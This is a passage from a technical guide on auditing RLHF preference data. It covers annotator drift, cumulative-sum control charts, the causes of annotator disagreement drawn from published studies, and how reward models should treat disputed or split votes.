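| 1 | 71% | −3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 68% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 66% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 65% | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 64% | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| 7 | 64% | 3.5 | 11.5 |

All seven batches are well inside the limits of the control chart, but the sum triggers an alarm at batch 7. The last batch with a sum of zero, here batch 2, roughly marks when the decline began, so the auditor should check the records for changes around batch 3. A second sum with the signs reversed detects rises.

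With these settings, the chart detects a lasting five-point fall after about five batches on average, with slightly fewer false alarms than the control chart. This method works only if the baseline stays fixed. If the auditor keeps recalculating it from recent batches, the baseline moves with any slow drift, and the drift never triggers an alarm.

### Remembered answers and comparisons that become too easy

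An annotator who recognizes a tracking comparison may repeat the earlier answer. The chart then stays flat even if that person now judges new comparisons differently. To prevent this, the auditor can show each annotator each comparison only once. If each annotator labels ten of 200 fixed comparisons per batch, the set lasts 20 batches. Using new comparisons of a fixed type avoids the problem altogether, but the prompts must always come from the same pool, because a change in the prompts could look like drift.

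Frozen responses also become less useful over time. As models improve, annotators get used to better answers, and a flaw that once divided them may become obvious. Once nearly everyone picks the same response, further shifts in the annotators' standard are harder to detect. Suppose their standard shifts enough to lower the gap between two responses by 0.5 on the reward model's scale. With 200 comparisons, a choice rate of 70% would fall to 59%, a drop of 3.5 standard errors, while a choice rate of 95% would fall to 92%, a drop of about two.

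The auditor should replace tracking comparisons before they become too easy. Running the old and new sets together for several batches provides a baseline for the new set while the old one is still informative.

### Changes in the comparisons

Agreement can fall because a batch contains more hard pairs, even if the annotators judge just as they did before. Suppose they agree on 81% of easy pairs and 61% of hard pairs. If hard pairs make up 30% of a batch, overall agreement is 75%. If their share rises to 55%, overall agreement falls to 70%. This can easily happen as a model improves, because its responses get closer in quality.

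To separate the two causes, the auditor calculates agreement for each kind of pair and applies the old mix to the new rates. Suppose agreement also slips to 79% on easy pairs and 59% on hard ones. The new batch's overall rate is then 68%, seven points lower than before. With the old mix, the rate would be 0.7 × 79% + 0.3 × 59% = 73%. The annotators therefore account for two of the seven points, and the harder mix for the other five.

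The auditor has to sort pairs by something other than the new labels, such as topic or source model, because defining hard pairs as those on which annotators disagreed would be circular.

Working conditions can change too. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had several chatbots score the same items repeatedly over a month. At one point every chatbot's scores jumped. The researchers attributed this to a change in the order of the items, because one more day of news could hardly alter a judgment about actions taken months or years earlier. Scores from a Mistral model kept drifting separately from the others, mostly because Mistral changed the system mid-month.

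The same reasoning applies to human annotators. If one annotator's choices change suddenly, the cause is probably specific to that person. If all the annotators' choices change on the same day, the auditor should first check the software, the display order and the instructions. A project that uses a language model as an annotator also needs tracking comparisons for the model, since an update can change its judgments without notice.

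### New guidelines, vendors and staff

When a project changes its guidelines or workforce, choice rates from before and after the change are no longer comparable. To make them comparable again, the project can use a bridging batch, a random sample of comparisons that annotators label under both the old and new conditions.

Suppose new guidelines tell annotators to penalize padding. The auditor draws 400 comparisons between a concise and a padded response, and gets two labels for each from different annotators, one under the old guidelines and one under the new. The two labels differ on 130 comparisons. Annotators who agree 73% of the time would differ on about 108 even under identical guidelines, so the 130 differences alone are little evidence that the new guidelines changed how annotators label.

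In 83 of the 130 changes, the padded response won under the old guidelines and the concise one won under the new. The other 47 went the opposite way. If the guidelines had no effect, the split would be about 65 to 65, with a standard error of √130 / 2 = 5.7. The observed split is 3.2 standard errors away. The new guidelines raised the choice rate for concise responses by (83 − 47) / 400 = 9 points.

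Annotators can't forget new guidelines once they have read them, so the auditor should keep a random part of the team on the old ones until the bridging batch is finished. When the vendor changes, the old and new vendors should both label the same sample in the same week under the same guidelines. Annotators from different vendors can differ even in how often they use the ends of the scale, as in HelpSteer3. If the guidelines and the vendor change together, the auditor needs labels from each vendor under both the old and new guidelines to separate the two effects.

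If annotators have stable identifiers, a developer can measure the effect of staff turnover without a special batch. Suppose the choice rate on tracking comparisons falls from 70% to 66% after the developer replaces 40% of the team. If the annotators who stayed still have a rate of 70% and the newcomers have a rate of 60%, the newcomers account for the whole fall. They may need training or have a different but reasonable standard.

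After a change, the auditor starts a new baseline and records the measured difference from the old one. The auditor can't use this difference to correct individual labels, because it is measured over the whole dataset, and there is no way to tell from a nine-point shift which comparisons would have been labeled differently.

### Measured drift

The largest public evidence of drift in judgments of language models comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public enter prompts and compare answers from two anonymous models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that voters judged unchanged models more harshly month after month for more than a year. During 2024, voters increasingly rejected both answers as bad, but when they did choose one, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the year as at the start.

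Among voters the study could follow for at least a month, the rate of such rejections rose by about 1.9 points a month, after controlling for who voted and which models they compared. Controlling for how many votes each person had already cast reduced the rise to 1.5 points a month, so practice explains only part of it. Newcomers were also pickier than earlier newcomers had been. Measured changes in the prompts, the interface and the way the site served the models did not explain the trend.

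A chart that tracked only which model won would have missed this drift. The drift might not harm a reward model trained on forced choices, since that model learns only the difference in reward between two responses. It would matter much more for datasets where annotators rate each response separately, or where "both are bad" counts as a tie. An auditor can detect it by asking annotators, on tracking comparisons, whether either response is acceptable. However, Arena's voters are volunteers without guidelines, so paid annotators may drift less, or differently.

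Drift can also happen within an hour or a day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, examined CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small images into ten categories. For 18 workers, accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second half of the session. Nine of them passed the dataset's attention checks. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so the images did not cause the decline. Severe decline affected under 1% of workers, and chance would produce a few such cases among so many people. One worker's accuracy fell to about 15% around images 100 to 120 and then recovered, yet this worker passed nine of the ten attention checks.

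Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Auditors should therefore plot choices against date, local time of day and position in the session. A lapse of 20 comparisons would not show up in an average over a batch.

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two researchers measured drift in their own judgments. Each labeled 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate, in two batches on different days. One found 5.6% of uses in 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with no trend within either batch. The difference is at the edge of what chance would produce. The other annotator's rate for 2026 papers stayed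 at about 11.5% in both batches, but rose to 17.9% in a separate set labeled later. That annotator reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, but the increase could also reflect the different examples in the later set.

The study included hidden repeats, and the annotator whose rate rose from 5.6% to 10.0% gave the same label both times on 84% of them. But each repeat was in the same batch as the original, so the repeats could not be used to measure a change between batches. Measuring that change would require repeating some first-batch items in the second batch.

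Citing earlier research, Zamaraeva and colleagues also note that how common a category is in a sample can change how readily people apply it. They therefore kept some older papers, which they expected to annoy them less, in the second batch. Similarly, if a safer model produces fewer harmful responses, annotators may start to mark milder ones as harmful. Calculating agreement with the old mix of items will not correct for such a change in the annotators.

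### Telling lasting change from noise

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a better design for repeats. The researchers asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, with 60 comparisons per session and up to five sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognize. Among the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, 6% to 20% of answers, depending on the comparison, differed from the person's usual choice. Answers were least stable on comparisons with many competing considerations.

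Repeating items within and between batches lets an auditor separate noise from lasting change. The formula that splits disagreement between two annotators into inconsistency and lasting differences also works for one annotator in two batches. Suppose annotators match their own earlier labels 80% of the time within a batch and 74% of the time between batches. The six-point drop implies an average squared change of 0.06, or a typical change of about 24 points in the chance of choosing A. The formula gives only the size of the change, so the auditor needs the choice rate to find its direction.

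The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. Models of the same person tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation −0.12).

A lasting change is not always a decline in quality. Some of the most consistent participants relied on fewer of the patients' details as the study went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that they may have been tired, or may have worked out what mattered to them. A developer would prefer the earlier labels if the participants were tired, but the later ones if they had worked out what mattered. An auditor who finds drift cannot tell from the choices alone which explanation is right, and so should ask annotators what changed.

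### The hypothesis that strain shifts preferences

If fatigue affects accuracy, other working conditions might affect preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose an audit framework based on this idea in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They hypothesize that annotators under sustained strain come to prefer responses that acknowledge feelings immediately, offer unconditional validation and delay advice.

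Strain could affect annotators' preferences in two ways. Annotators may carry it over from other assignments, such as labeling violent content, in which case their preferences should depend on what they worked on before. Or distressing prompts in the preference work itself may cause it, in which case preferences should drift within a session and shift on particular topics as the share of recent prompts that are distressing rises.

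Few datasets record how annotators feel, so the framework relies on timestamps and topics. An auditor would calculate the share of sensitive prompts in each annotator's recent work, the length of sessions and the gaps between judgments. The auditor would then check whether shifts in the labels coincide with changes in these measures, and whether many annotators shift at once. The hypothesis gains support if the labels still drift after adjusting for topic, model version and guidelines, and loses support if they don't.

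Their numerical example shows how much shared conditions can reduce the information in a large workforce's labels. Suppose 1,000 annotators give one label each and work in clusters of 200 that share a vendor, region or schedule, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Adding clusters would help much more than enlarging the existing ones.

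The correlation makes a shift harder to detect but does not cause it. If annotators give 20% of their labels under strain, and strain moves their choices by 15 percentage points, the average choice rate moves by three points regardless of the correlation. With 48 effective annotators, the standard error is about seven points, so one batch would not reveal the shift.

A three-point shift could still affect training. Moving a choice rate from 50% to 53% widens the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses by 0.12. At the theoretical optimum of reinforcement learning, this multiplies the odds of the favored response by exp(0.12 / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

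These values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis but have not measured drift in preference data. They say that nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference annotators, and that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling. Their planned pilot study examines only the outputs of public models, so it cannot show whether strain caused any patterns it finds. A developer could test the idea more directly by shuffling the order of prompts that annotators would see anyway, then checking whether choices on tracking comparisons differ after a run of distressing prompts.

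### The gap in public data

Outside researchers would need dated records of the same paid annotators comparing language model responses over months and repeating some comparisons. No such dataset appears to be public. Arena's votes cover a long period, but voters write their own prompts. The kidney study lasted two weeks and did not use language model responses, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retested ten people after three days.

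*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) provides the longest controlled record, though it covers preferences in everyday life. It surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks about 52 preferences, such as food, planning and attitudes to risk. Participants also named an event they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of those six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement is probably ordinary inconsistency, because the figure isn't compared with periods in which nothing happened. The result suggests that some people's tastes can change within weeks, but it doesn't show how much their judgments of chatbot responses change.

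## Finding the causes of disagreement

Two annotators may choose opposite responses because one missed a mistake, because they read the prompt or guidelines differently, or because they want different things from a language model. The agreement rate falls by the same amount in each case. To tell these causes apart, an auditor reads a sample of disputed comparisons and tests the explanations this suggests.

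### Reading disputed comparisons

1. The auditor draws about 100 disputed comparisons at random and mixes in about 50 on which annotators agreed.

2. Two reviewers get the prompts, responses and guidelines. They don't see the labels or know which comparisons are disputed, because someone who knows that most annotators chose A will tend to find reasons for A.

3. The reviewers practice on a separate set, discuss it, and write a list of causes with an example of each.

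4. Working alone on the main sample, each reviewer marks every feature that could lead annotators to choose differently. "Nothing visible" is one of the options.

5. The auditor measures the reviewers' agreement before they discuss their answers.

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) followed a similar order when they sorted Anthropic's preference data by the human values it expressed. After several rounds of practice and discussion, five people independently coded the same 200 items, with an alpha of 0.85. They started on the main set of 6,501 only after this.

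Comparisons on which annotators agreed serve as a control. Most pairs of responses differ in length, so reviewers will often mark length as a possible cause of disagreement. If they mark it in 40% of disputed comparisons and 35% of agreed ones, length explains little of the disagreement. If they mark it in only 10% of agreed ones, it probably matters. A sample of 100 comparisons gives only a rough estimate of each cause's share. For a cause found in 20 of them, the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 28%.

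Reviewers can mark several causes, so requiring identical lists is a strict test of their agreement. Krippendorff's alpha can count partial matches by using MASI distance. If one reviewer marks length and the other marks length and format, they share one of two causes, an overlap of 1/2. MASI multiplies this by 2/3 because one list contains the other, giving a similarity of 1/3.

### Evidence that separates the causes

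Reading the responses can suggest possible causes of a disagreement, but annotators may make the same choice for different reasons. In the sky comparison, one annotator may pick the warm, false answer because they believe it, while another may know it is false but think warmth matters more to a child. Reviewers can't tell from the responses which reason an annotator had, so the auditor needs other evidence.

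| Cause | What reviewers find | Evidence for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed mistake | One response contains a checkable error | Annotators change their choice when someone points out the error |
| Slip or guess | Often nothing | The annotator's own answer changes on hidden repeats |
| Unclear prompt | The responses answer different readings of the prompt | The dispute disappears once the prompt specifies a reading |
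| Unclear guideline | The guideline is silent, or its rules favor opposite responses | Annotators disagree about which response the guideline favors |
| Differing taste | The responses differ in length, format or tone | Each annotator shows the same preference elsewhere but finds both responses acceptable |
| Differing values | The responses differ in what they permit, refuse or condemn | The preference is stable, and annotators find the other response unacceptable |

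### Ten causes in two datasets

*Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, is the most detailed published reading of disputed preference data. It covers two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and counts a comparison as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. For HelpSteer2, a one-point difference between an annotator's scores for the two responses counted as a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

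The researchers developed a list of causes from 100 diverging examples per dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new examples from each dataset. When only identical lists of causes counted as agreement, kappa was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Alpha with MASI distance was 0.68 and 0.62, respectively.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
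| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to about 160%, so a typical example had more than one cause. Most differences between the datasets are within the margin of error for samples this small. The difference in refusals is an exception, and MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which tend to elicit refusals.

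Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator error, with style, complexity or underspecified prompts playing a part in over 75% of cases. Their evidence shows that most comparisons with diverging judgments contain something to disagree about, but it is weaker evidence that this caused the disagreement. Their list of causes has no category for slips or guesses, which leave no trace in the text, and they did not code comparisons that annotators agreed on as a control.

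Accidental mistakes could cause many of these disagreements. If four annotators each choose wrongly on a random 10% of comparisons, they will disagree on 34% of comparisons. Three annotators with the same error rate would disagree on 27%. The rates of 39% and 24% are therefore not directly comparable, because the two datasets have different numbers of labels per comparison. Agreement between pairs of annotators can be compared directly, and it was also lower on MultiPref, with a weighted kappa of 0.268 against 0.389 on the other dataset.

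### What reward models learn from disputes

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models can distinguish disputed comparisons from agreed ones. They trained models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, either on the majority label or on every annotator's label, and applied them to held-out comparisons. The table gives the average probability that a model assigned to the response it favored.

| Comparisons | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
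| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the models favored one response about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the models were slightly less confident when annotators were divided. Training on all labels lowered confidence everywhere, but did little to separate the comparisons that divided annotators from those they agreed on.

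The MultiPref model trained on all labels gave a probability of 0.66 where annotators disagreed, which is reasonable if they split three to one. The problem was that it gave almost the same probability where they agreed. The model trained on majority labels shared this problem and was also overconfident where annotators disagreed.

As an alternative, the researchers trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each response, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The gap between two responses then follows

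r_A − r_B ~ Normal(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

where ρ allows for annotators judging similar responses alike. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 represents a tie, a gap from 0.5 to 1.5 a slight preference for A, and anything larger a significant one. Training matches these probabilities to the annotators' actual labels.

Suppose two comparisons have the same average gap of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 in the first and 2 in the second. For the first, the model predicts that 2% of annotators significantly prefer A and almost none significantly prefer B. For the second, it predicts 31% for A and 16% for B. An ordinary reward model would give both comparisons the same score difference.

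The new models predicted individual preferences about as accurately as ordinary ones, at 66% to 68%, and were better at finding disputes. To measure how well the models found disputes, the researchers used AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random disputed comparison as more divisive than a random agreed one. Ordinary models scored 0.44 to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. The distributional model scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and a version that predicted the full spread of HelpSteer2's five-point ratings scored 0.648. The new models are good enough to help choose which comparisons should get extra labels, but much too weak to replace those labels.

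### Testing the written rules

If reviewers suspect the guidelines, the auditor can check how often the rules settle a comparison at all. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, propose a way to measure this. For each rule, or principle, a judge decides which response follows it better, or that neither does. Each comparison then falls into one of three groups:

- Consensus: at least one principle favors a response, and none favors the other.
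- Conflict: two principles favor opposite responses.
- Indifference: no principle favors either response.

Four measures describe how annotators use this freedom. *Arbitrariness* is the share of consensus comparisons on which the annotator picks the response that the principles oppose. The *supremacy* of one principle over another is the share of conflicts between them in which the annotator sides with the first. *Priority* is a weight for each principle, fitted so that the difference between two principles' weights predicts supremacy, using the same formula that relates a reward model's scores to choices. *Discrepancy* is the share of pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite order.

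Suppose a guideline tells annotators to favor responses that are helpful, avoid harm and refer people to experts. Of 1,000 comparisons, these principles are in consensus on 450, in conflict on 200 and indifferent on 350. Annotators choose against the consensus in 90 of the 450, so arbitrariness is 20%. In 120 of the conflicts, helpfulness favors "take an aspirin" while referral favors "see a doctor". Annotators choose "see a doctor" in 90 of these 120, so the supremacy of referral over helpfulness is 0.75, and referral's weight is higher than helpfulness's by ln 3, or about 1.1.

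The 350 indifferent comparisons suggest that the guideline is missing a rule. A supremacy near 0.5 would suggest that the guideline needs an order of priority for its principles. The auditor should also calculate supremacy for each annotator, because 0.5 can mean either that every annotator switches between the two principles or that half the team always favors one and half always favors the other.

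Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles from an earlier public consultation to Anthropic's harmlessness data and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, with GPT-4o as the judge. The principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of comparisons. When there was a consensus among the principles, human labels contradicted it 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. When principles conflicted, Anthropic's annotators sided most with those that reject conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and least with those that favor helpfulness, obedience and free speech.

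Anthropic had largely let annotators decide for themselves what "harmful" meant, and they never saw these principles, so the 28.9% does not mean that they broke their rules. A consensus can also rest on GPT-4o's reading of a single principle out of 21. When GPT-4o chose between the responses, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, compared with 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Some of the apparent arbitrariness may therefore come from the choice of judge.

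Reward models trained on the human labels ranked the principles much as the annotators did, with a discrepancy of 14% to 21% in Anthropic's data. For language models trained with those reward models, the discrepancy was 44% for Mistral-7B and 71% for Llama-3 8B. The researchers infer that this training may not pass on human priorities. But the Llama model chose against the consensus 67% of the time, which is worse than chance, so it may simply have been bad at comparing responses in a prompt.

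An auditor should use the guidelines that annotators actually received, and have people check a sample of the judge's decisions. For disputed comparisons, it also helps to ask annotators separately which response the guideline favors and which they prefer. If they disagree about which response the guideline favors, the guideline is unclear. If they agree about that but prefer different responses, they understand the rule and have different tastes or values. Rewriting the rule and measuring agreement again can't distinguish these cases, because annotators may follow a clear rule that they think is wrong.

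### Inferring an annotator's rules from labels

Annotators can't always explain their choices accurately, and asking them takes time. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) instead infers each person's rules from their labels. A language model first marks which concepts appear in each text, such as "ammunition" or "the model changes the subject". A simple model for each annotator then learns which concepts, or combinations of them, lead that person to label a text unsafe. It assumes a text is safe unless some concept counts against it. Comparing two annotators' models shows which rules only one annotator seems to use.

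The researchers first tested the method on labels from five language models. Its predictions were 71% to 83% accurate on responses about drugs and weapons, and 74% to 80% accurate on a second dataset. The abstract's claim of more than 80% accuracy therefore holds only for some models on the first dataset. Inferred rules that combined concepts flagged 47% to 78% of the texts the annotator had labeled unsafe.

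Two other tests support the method. The researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules reflected the difference. They also edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts that made them unsafe under the inferred rules. The annotator's new label matched the prediction for a majority of these texts.

Oesterling and colleagues then turned to human labels in DICES. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans judge the last chatbot response in each of 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke the chatbot. Oesterling and colleagues compared the rules inferred from each person's labels with those inferred from a safety expert's. Some annotators misunderstood the task and labeled a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead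 of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers attribute these objections to unclear policy.

All three patterns concern annotators who were stricter than the expert, because the comparison covers only extra reasons to label a text unsafe. Yet the crowd's majority vote was more lenient than the expert's label on 30% of conversations, which is most of the 34% on which they differed. Explaining the lenient cases would require looking for rules that the expert seems to use and the annotator does not. The study also appears to include 19 annotators whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast.

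Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that inferred rules also cannot show why someone holds them. They add that the line between unclear policy and differing values is often blurry. For example, a decision about whether changing the subject is an adequate response clarifies the policy, but it also favors one set of values over another.

### How much annotators' backgrounds explain

DICES was designed for comparing demographic groups. All 104 annotators who remained after quality checks judged every conversation, and each of the four largest racial or ethnic groups had 21 to 25 members. Latine annotators agreed with one another most on a chance-corrected measure, but White annotators agreed most, and multiracial annotators least, when agreement was measured as the share who chose the most popular answer.

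Agreement within groups does not show whether the groups disagree with each other. Small mistakes can also change the labels, because a conversation counted as unsafe if the annotator answered "yes" to any of 16 questions. An annotator who mistakenly answers "yes" to each question 2% of the time would label about 28% of safe conversations as unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from such errors.

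Oesterling and colleagues found rules that distinguished some groups. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly before changing the subject. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. But with many possible rules and only 350 conversations, some rule would probably separate any two groups, even random ones. Repeating the analysis after randomly reassigning people to groups would show how many such rules to expect by chance.

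PRISM has more participants, but less overlap in what they rated. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people and linked every rating to a detailed profile of the participant. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), the participants came from 75 countries and included samples of 300 from the UK and the US, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. But participants wrote their own prompts, so a difference between two groups' scores may reflect what they asked about. A representative sample also includes few people from small groups, since a group that makes up 5% of the population has only 15 members in a sample of 300.

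Combining traits makes the groups even smaller. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a statistical analysis of safety ratings, estimated effects close to zero for some rare combinations. But one of the intervals ran from −3.8 to 3.1, wide enough to allow a very large effect in either direction.

These group differences are compatible with the finding by Ghafouri and colleagues that background hardly predicts who is inconsistent, because two groups can hold opposite views and be equally consistent about them. Background can also shift a group's average while predicting little about any one member. Suppose one group labels 40% of conversations unsafe and an equally large group labels 30%, and individual rates within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points. Group membership then explains 25 / (25 + 225), or 10%, of the variance in individual rates.

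An auditor can test whether annotators' backgrounds contribute to disagreement by comparing pairs of annotators. If pairs from the same group disagree on 30% of comparisons and pairs from different groups disagree on 32%, background accounts for about two of the 32 percentage points. Repeatedly shuffling the group labels among annotators shows whether chance alone would often produce a gap that large. If the gap is real, interviews can help establish whether the groups hold different values or read the guidelines differently.

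### Agreement on what is acceptable

Annotators who disagree about the best response may still agree that several are good enough. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that picking one winner hides this agreement. For example, one person may say Malaysia became independent in 1957, when Malaya gained independence, and another may say 1963, when the present federation formed. Both answers are defensible, but a procedure that keeps only the more popular one treats the other as a losing response.

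To look for such cases, Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or not, without having to choose between them. Three participants judged three responses to each of 107 prompts. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more participants. They interpret this as widespread consensus that choosing a single winner would conceal.

The 79% is no higher than chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If each of them had accepted a random 65%, a given response would have won a majority with probability

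3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³ = 0.72

and at least two of the three responses to a prompt would have done so with probability

3 × 0.72² × 0.28 + 0.72³ = 0.81

The headline figure therefore shows that participants accepted many responses, not that they agreed about which ones to accept. Chua and colleagues reply to a similar objection by noting that participants' choices aligned with the consensus 71% to 100% of the time. But if a participant accepts a response, only one of the other two has to accept it for a majority, which would happen 88% of the time by chance.

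Participants showed signs of some real agreement. The paper's other counts imply a Fleiss' kappa for acceptability between 0.08 and 0.30, which is somewhat more agreement than chance would predict. Some participants also described a coherent local point of view in their written reasons for accepting a less popular response.

Reward models also discard less than the argument implies, because a response that narrowly loses can still score close to the winner. However, the later reinforcement learning step does favor the higher score.

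An auditor can test whether disputes tend to involve two acceptable responses by asking annotators whether each response is acceptable, as well as which is better. The auditor then compares how often annotators accept the response they didn't prefer in disputed and agreed comparisons. If they accept it in 80% of disputed comparisons but only 30% of agreed ones, many of the disputes are between two responses that both sides find acceptable. If the two rates are about the same, disputes are no more likely than other comparisons to involve two acceptable responses.

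## Deciding what to do with disputed labels

Once an auditor knows why annotators disagree, the developer must decide what the reward model should learn from the disputed comparisons. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), the more common approach is to give each item a single label, typically by majority vote. A vote can correct careless mistakes, but it also erases real differences of taste, so how the developer handles a disputed label should depend on why annotators disagreed.

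| Treatment | Cause it suits | Cost or risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct the guideline and relabel | Unclear guideline | New labels for every comparison the rule affects |
| Add annotators | Slips and guesses | Two or more extra labels per comparison |
| Ask an expert to decide | Missed mistakes | A high price per label, and one person's standard |
| Drop the comparison | Unclear prompt, or two bad responses | Wasted labels, and fewer examples of hard topics |
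| Give it less weight | Doubtful label, cause unknown | Training still pushes toward the winner |
| Train on the share of votes | Differing taste | Several labels per comparison |
| Keep every label, with identifiers | Differing values | Several labels, and a decision about whose values the model should follow |

Correcting a guideline can take more work than developers expect. If a new rule penalizes padding, the developer has to relabel all comparisons that involve padding, including undisputed ones, because annotators may have agreed on the wrong response.

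Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend resolving disagreement where a task has one true answer and preserving it where people must draw on their own beliefs. They also warn against defining a vague concept too strictly. In a story they retell, researchers at UCLA wrote such detailed rules for classifying violence on television that *America's Funniest Home Videos* was put in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The annotators agreed well with one another, but few viewers would have agreed with them.

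A single comparison can involve both kinds of question. In the sky comparison, a physicist can determine which response is true, but the guideline has to specify whether truth matters more than warmth. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly recommends expert labels where annotators mistake fluent wrong answers for correct ones, and a separate label for each rule where helpfulness conflicts with safety.

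### A vote of three to two

Suppose three annotators choose A and two choose B. The reward model gives A a probability P, and training minimizes

loss = −s × ln P − (1 − s) × ln(1 − P)

where s is the target. A majority vote sets s to 1, which is a hard label. The share of votes sets s to 0.6, a soft label. The pull toward A is s − P, multiplied by the comparison's weight.

| Treatment | Target for A | Pull toward A when the scores are equal | Gap at which the pull stops |
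| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0.5 | Never |
| Majority vote at one-fifth weight | 1 | 0.1 | Never |
| Share of votes | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| All five labels as separate rows | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Removal | None | 0 | Set by other comparisons |

Keeping all five labels as separate rows gives the same target as using the share of votes, but the comparison counts five times as much. Reducing the weight of a majority vote for A slows training toward A but doesn't change the target.

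If the comparison has a right answer and every annotator is right 80% of the time, a three-to-two vote is no better evidence than a single label, because two votes on each side cancel and leave one that is right 80% of the time. Adding annotators helps in this case. If the comparison is a matter of taste, more votes only give a better estimate of what share of people prefer each response.

The treatments also differ when the reward model is trained on many similar comparisons. Suppose 60% of all annotators prefer concise responses to detailed ones, and five randomly chosen annotators judge each pair.

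| Treatment | Share of targets that favor the concise response | Gap the reward model learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of votes | 60% | 0.41 |
| Majority vote | 68% | 0.77 |
| Only unanimous comparisons | 88% | 2.03 |

Removing disputed comparisons exaggerates the preference most, and here it also discards 91% of the data. Reinforcement learning then magnifies the exaggeration. At its theoretical optimum, with a penalty strength of 0.5, these gaps multiply the odds of a concise response by 2.3, 4.6 and 58.

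### Soft labels in practice

A share based on five votes is imprecise, with a standard error of about 22 percentage points. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) found that with only a few votes per CIFAR-10H image, training on individual votes worked better than training on the share. One of their methods draws a random vote for each image on every pass through the data. On average, this has the same objective as training on the share. With the full set of votes, the methods performed equally well.

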